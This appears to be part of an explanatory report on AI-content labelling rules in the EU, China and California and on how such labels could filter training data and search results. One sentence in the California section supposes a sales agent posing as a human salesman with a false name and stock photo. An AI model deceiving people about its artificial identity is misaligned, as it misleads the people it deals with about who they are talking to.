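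The second label goes into the file's metadata. The standard prescribes a field called `AIGC`, which looks like this with explanations in place of the values:

```
AIGC: {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "(the AI service)",
  "ProduceID": "(its number for this item)",
  "ReservedCode1": "(for security data)",
  "ContentPropagator": "(the platform)",
  "PropagateID": "(its number for this item)",
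  "ReservedCode2": "(for security data)"
}
```

The EU's code asks providers to mark files in a broadly similar way. The main difference is what happens next, because in China the platforms that distribute content also have to check it:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells readers so and uses the value 1.
2. If the metadata has no label but the user declares that AI generated the content, the platform tells readers that it may be AI-generated and uses the value 2.
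3. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it tells readers that it suspects AI and uses the value 3.

A value of 3 lets a platform record that it isn't sure whether AI generated the text, which no label in Git can do. It also makes platforms depend on detectors. If these are as imprecise as the ones Horikawa and colleagues tested on commits, many of the people suspected of using AI will have written the text themselves.

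Users who publish AI-generated content through a platform have to declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or offer others a tool for doing so. The ban on forging also covers deliberately false labels, which Article 50 doesn't address. Someone who loses the metadata by pasting a report into a web form presumably doesn't break the rule, because they aren't acting maliciously.

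The Measures have no exception for human review, so an expert's careful review can remove the need for a label on the water report in the EU, but not in China.

Plain text is a weak point here as well, because an email's text or a pasted paragraph has no `AIGC` field. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so once someone removes the visible notice, the platform can rely only on the user's declaration and its own suspicion that the text is AI-generated.

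### California: deceptive bots, and images but not text

California's 2018 bot-disclosure law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

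California's law is much narrower than the EU's first duty, which applies regardless of intent. An agent that doesn't mention that it is an AI may not break California's law, but one that poses as a human salesman, with a false name, a stock photo and invented details about his life, is much more likely to.

Two definitions also make it uncertain whether the law covers agents' emails. The law defines a bot as an automated account where a person is behind none, or almost none, of the actions or posts. The sales agent's own address fits, but Dana's mailbox might not, because she also writes from it herself. The law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, and a private email doesn't obviously appear on any of these.

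The newer AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, sounds more relevant. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a hidden label in the content. The hidden label records the company, the system and its version, the time and a unique ID.

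All three duties apply only to images, video and audio, although the act's definition of generative AI mentions text. If the agent illustrated the water report with a generated picture of a reservoir, the picture might need a hidden label, but the ten pages of text around it would not.

### The same three items under each law

This table gives the most likely answers, on the assumption that each item reaches people in the place concerned.

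| Item | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Code needs no mark. The vendor must make the agent disclose itself if it deals with people directly. Unsettled for the message. | Unsettled. Text is covered, and there is no exception for code. | No label |
| Sales email | The provider must make the agent identify itself, for instance at the top. It must also watermark longer emails if it follows the code. | A public AI service must add a visible notice. Unsettled for a company's in-house agent. | The company must not use the agent to deceive. Unsettled whether the law covers email. |
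| Skimmed report | The company must add a visible label. The provider must mark the file. | The provider must add a visible notice and metadata. The company must declare AI use if it publishes on a platform. | No label for the text |

The provider's duty to mark text in the EU may not apply until December, depending on the agent's age.

These laws apply least to commits, although most of the labels in public records are on commits. In the EU, much depends on whether uploading a commit counts as interacting. The guidelines require that information can flow both ways, but one message and one reply can be enough, and the AI can start the conversation. A pull request that asks for a review seems to qualify if the agent will handle the reply. A commit that the agent uploads to Dana's own project, where nobody is expected to answer, probably doesn't.

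If the agent does have to disclose itself, nobody has settled whether a co-author line is enough. The line names the agent and appears beside Dana's name, so a maintainer who reads it learns both facts the Commission wants disclosed. But the guidelines also require a notice that people can't easily overlook, and the line comes at the end of a commit message that many reviewers never open. The description at the top of the pull request would be a safer place for the notice.

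China's labelling rules are hard to apply to commits in practice. A source file is usually plain text, with no header to store an `AIGC` field, and Git has no such field either. A hosting service in China could add a notice to the page, but only if the authorities regard it as a platform that distributes content to the public.

In China, it is unsettled whether Dana's company counts as providing an AI service when its agent emails Ola. The country's rules on generative AI exclude companies that use the technology without offering it to the public. If Dana's company built its own sales agent, it could argue that Ola is only receiving an email and isn't using an AI service. The argument is weaker if the company bought the agent from a vendor that sells to everyone. In the EU, by contrast, building the agent would add to the company's duties, because it would take on the provider's as well.

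The answer for the report is clearest in the EU, though one detail is unsettled in China. China's duty to declare applies to people who publish through somebody else's platform, such as a social network. A company that posts a report on its own website has no platform to declare it to, unless the website itself counts as one.

### Fines and compliance

In the EU, a company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those whose provider also makes the underlying model. Anyone can complain to an authority, so Ola could if the sales agent didn't identify itself.

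China's Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties. California's AI Transparency Act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, but the Act does not cover text. The state's bot law sets no specific fine.

Neither the Commission's guidelines nor its questions and answers mention a case of an authority fining or investigating anyone under Article 50. The guidelines came out before Article 50 applied, and two months would be quick for a case anyway. None of the three laws requires companies to publish how much of their output is labelled, so outsiders would have to measure compliance themselves.

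Researchers could test this fairly easily for agents by giving twenty of them the same tasks, such as emailing a stranger about a product, opening a pull request in a test project and writing a report as a PDF. They could check whether each agent identified itself and whom it was acting for, and what marks it left in the file. Unlike a count of public commits, this test would cover only agents' work, so the share with a label would be the disclosure rate, at least for those tasks and default settings.

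## Using labels to filter training data and search results

The machine-readable marks that the EU and China require could help people who collect far more text or code than they can read. A company that trains language models may want to keep AI output out of its training data. A researcher who studies programmers may want only human work, and a search company may want to rank a traveller's own account of a hotel above a generated one. The simplest way to do this is to remove or demote everything with an AI label.

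### What a filter leaves behind

Removing the labelled items leaves only the unlabelled ones, so the earlier formula for an unlabelled item also gives the AI share of what remains. This table starts with 1,000 items, of which 400 are AI-made.

| Disclosure rate | AI items left | AI share after filtering | AI share if 5% of human items have false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 33% | 34% |
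| 50% | 200 | 25% | 26% |
| 75% | 100 | 14% | 15% |
| 90% | 40 | 6% | 7% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

At a disclosure rate of 25%, the filter hardly helps. False labels barely change the AI share, but they cause the filter to remove 30 of the 600 human items in every row.

The unlabelled AI text that passes the filter may also be worse than the labelled text it removes, because publishers who label their AI text may check it more carefully.

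### Model collapse

Much of the worry about AI text in training data comes from an experiment that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. With no original text after the first round, the models got worse and began to produce text that the first model would never have written. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

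When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the village will be missing from the successor's training data, and so from the text it generates to train the next model. In the simplest version of the theory, facts keep disappearing this way until the model has only one possible output.

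That prediction assumes that each round's data replaces the previous round's. According to *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), earlier researchers found that models avoid collapse if developers keep the old data and add to it, although this alone doesn't make each generation better than the last. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that mixing in synthetic (AI-generated) data is safe only while its share stays below a limit that depends on the task.

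Developers now deliberately generate some training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on the right mixture of natural and synthetic text can improve a model, though synthetic textbooks produced signs of collapse. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), mixtures with original web text beat purely synthetic text for every prompt tested. The quality of the natural text matters too. *DataOrchestra* (2026) mixed 10 billion tokens of raw web text with 10 billion tokens of model-rewritten text. For two earlier rewriting methods, choosing the highest-scoring raw and rewritten text worked more reliably than choosing both at random.

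These results weaken the case for removing all AI text, but labels would still be useful to developers. Developers know which model wrote the text they generate themselves and how much of it they are adding, but they don't know either of these things about AI text from the web. A label naming the model and its role in writing the text would help them control the mixture they train on.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The experiments with mixed data suggest that this doesn't hold in general. If it did hold for real training, labels would be nearly useless, because cutting the AI share from 40% to 0.1% would take a disclosure rate above 99.8%.

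### Studying human programmers

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who study how people write software must now find and exclude agents' work, as they already do with simpler bots. Otherwise they could mistake a long exchange between a programmer and an agent for a discussion between colleagues.

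They list signs of more than two dozen agents, with approximate numbers of matches on GitHub on 20 October 2025. These are some of the largest:

| Where to look | What to look for | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | `CLAUDE.md` | 110,000 |
| Commit authors and co-authors | `noreply@anthropic.com` | 2.7 million |
| Branch names | `codex/` | 2.1 million |
| Tags on pull requests | `codex` | 2.3 million |

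Such lists go out of date quickly. Cursor moved its instructions from a file called `.cursorrules` to a folder called `.cursor`. `AGENTS.md` used to indicate Codex, but many agents now read it, so it indicates only that a project uses some agent. Claude Code's workflow didn't include pull requests until 29 September 2025, so a list based on earlier pull requests would have left it out. An outdated search still runs without errors, but it finds fewer agents and counts the rest as people. Robbes and colleagues therefore started a shared collection that lists the period in which each sign is valid, and asked other researchers to help maintain it.

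Unlabelled agent commits can badly distort a result. Suppose a researcher wants the average length of human commit messages in a project where people made 600 commits with 10-word messages and agents made 400 with 73-word messages, the typical lengths that Horikawa and colleagues found for people and Claude Code. The correct average is 10 words, but without a filter the researcher would get 35. Removing labelled commits lowers the average to 31 words if 25% of agent commits are labelled, and to 14 if 90% are.

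A stricter researcher could exclude every project with any sign of an agent. This would catch some unlabelled agent work, since many projects with agent files have no labelled commits, but it would also discard much human work. In the earlier example of 20 projects, each with 100 commits of which 15 were labelled, it would remove 1,700 unlabelled commits along with the 300 labelled ones.

Even a perfect filter would not settle what counts as human work, a question Robbes and colleagues leave open. If nearly every programmer uses an agent, removing all assisted commits would keep only those from a small and unusual group of people.

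A study of programmers that uses only old data doesn't need labels, but it can't describe programmers today. Model developers can also use only old data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used DCLM-Pool, a collection of web text from before 2023 that probably contains little AI text. However, a model trained only on DCLM-Pool would know nothing about later events.

### A quarter of web pages

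*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies many training datasets. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, a share that had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

They used detectors rather than labels, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when almost any page flagged as AI text had to be a false positive. Removing labelled pages would reduce the share of AI text from 24% to 19% if 25% of AI pages were labelled, and to 3% if 90% were.

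A dataset builder can also reduce the AI share by choosing which websites to include. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites but only 11.6% from the best connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Keeping only that top group would reduce the AI share as much as filtering by label would if about 58% of AI text were labelled, but it would discard 97% of the pages.

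### Labelling part of a page

Abaris has proposed an `AI-Disclosure` header that is sent with a web page and is meant partly for crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. A separate proposal would put a tag in the page's HTML, the code that describes its structure. Both label the whole page, so neither suits a news page that has an AI summary beside a reporter's article.

In January 2026 Weekly (2026), in *Element-level AI content disclosure in HTML*, proposed a label for individual parts of a page. It has four values: `none`, `ai-assisted`, `ai-generated` and `autonomous`. A simplified example might look like this:

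```
<section ai-disclosure="none">
  The reporter's article
</section>
<aside ai-disclosure="ai-generated">
  The summary
</aside>
```

A crawler that read these labels could keep the article and drop the summary.

Weekly and Abaris then began working together in a group hosted by W3C, which develops many web standards. The group aims to help publishers comply with Article 50, according to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*. It planned a 5 October vote on its final draft report, according to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure CG Monthly Meeting* (2026). Approval wouldn't make the proposal a web standard, because W3C hosts such groups without endorsing their work.

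Participants in a March meeting, recorded in W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026), pointed out that `none` might mean the publisher has disclosed nothing rather than that no AI took part. They also noted that someone may give a model rough bullet points and get back a finished memo, which makes it unclear who wrote the first draft. Weekly agreed that the line between assisted and generated text was probably the fuzziest part of the proposal. He also expects all web content to involve some AI within a few years, in which case a filter that kept only `none` would remove nearly the whole web.

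### Who reads the labels

Google already reads an AI label on some forum posts. Google's *Discussion forum (DiscussionForumPosting) structured data* describes the `digitalSourceType` field, which a forum can use to mark a post as written by a trained model or by a simpler program such as an automatic reply bot. Search Engine Journal reported in March 2026 that Google had added the field.

Google's field for labelling AI-generated forum posts is optional, and Google assumes that a post without it is human-made. If forum posts had the same AI share as web pages and nobody labelled them, that assumption would be wrong for about one post in four. Platforms in China, by contrast, can record that they suspect a post is AI-generated. Google doesn't say in its documentation whether the label affects a post's ranking.

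Google is stricter with merchants who list products in its shopping results. Since April 2024, they have had to put any AI-written title or description in a separate field and mark it as generated, according to Google's *2024 Merchant Center product data specification update* (2024). Merchants have a reason to cooperate, because they need the listing and the label doesn't exclude them from it. But if a merchant puts generated text in the ordinary field, the listing looks the same as one written by hand.

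Some publishers can already produce such marks. Drupal's *AI Disclosure* documents an add-on for Drupal, free software for running websites. The add-on records nine grades of AI involvement, from `human_only` to `ai_deepfake`, and writes the `digitalSourceType` field into the page. A blogger who commented on Eden, *Metadata for AI Generated Outputs*, uses the same field to separate human, joint and AI-written posts. However, Google's instructions cover forum posts, not blogs.

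The builders of open training datasets have shown less interest. FineWeb and DCLM, two large datasets drawn from Common Crawl, filter pages by language and quality, but neither has a documented filter for AI labels or uses an AI detector. DCLM's quality filter may favour AI text. According to *Gaperon* (2025), DCLM's builders trained the filter to prefer text resembling two sets of examples, one of them AI-generated instructions.

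Quality filters can also let through nonsense. Some website owners set traps that feed crawlers endless machine-made pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) checked two crawls used in FineWeb and found that one of the 36 trap pages they had captured was in the finished dataset. The page was word salad about the Red Sox and Las Vegas, yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page among more than 443 million does no harm, but it shows that a filter can accept text without checking whether it makes sense. Labelling wouldn't have helped either, because people who set traps for crawlers won't label the pages.

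An AI company that watermarks its models' text can also search a crawl for that watermark without help from publishers. This would still miss text from other companies' models.

### Reasons to omit a label, or to fake one

The more a filter relies on labels, the more it changes who applies them. Suppose 90% of AI-made pages have a label and a search engine starts to rank labelled pages lower. If half of the publishers who label their pages then stop doing so, the disclosure rate falls to 45%. In the example with 400 AI-made items in 1,000, the AI share of the unlabelled items rises from 6% to 27%.

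Before any of the current proposals, Monahan wrote in *I wish to propose a META tag for AI Generated content* that publishers greatly feared search penalties for AI content. He still wanted search engines to consider his tag when judging a page's value, which would give those publishers a good reason not to use it.

At the March meeting, the group's chair, Fabien Gandon, said that many good labelling formats had failed because publishers had no incentive to adopt them. He said that PICS, an early web format for rating a page's content, did better than P3P, an early format for describing a site's privacy policy, because PICS helped with indexing. Weekly suggested that search engines could similarly make pages with an AI disclosure more visible. This might increase the number of labels, but a publisher of generated text could get the same added visibility by labelling it `none`.

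If training companies drop pages labelled as AI-generated, a newspaper that doesn't want its articles used for training can label them all as AI-generated. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are AI-made and half of those have a label, while publishers falsely label 10% of the 760 human pages. The filter then removes 196 pages, and 76 of them (39%) are human work. Those 76 pages may also be more valuable than the average human page, because the publishers with the most valuable text may be the most eager to keep it out of training data.

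The newspaper could also lose readers if a false label led search engines to lower its ranking. But a web server can send different versions of a page to different visitors, so the newspaper could show the label only to training crawlers.

Publishers can already ask crawlers to stay away from their websites through a file called `robots.txt`. If training companies reliably respected these requests, publishers would have little reason to use a false AI label for the same purpose.
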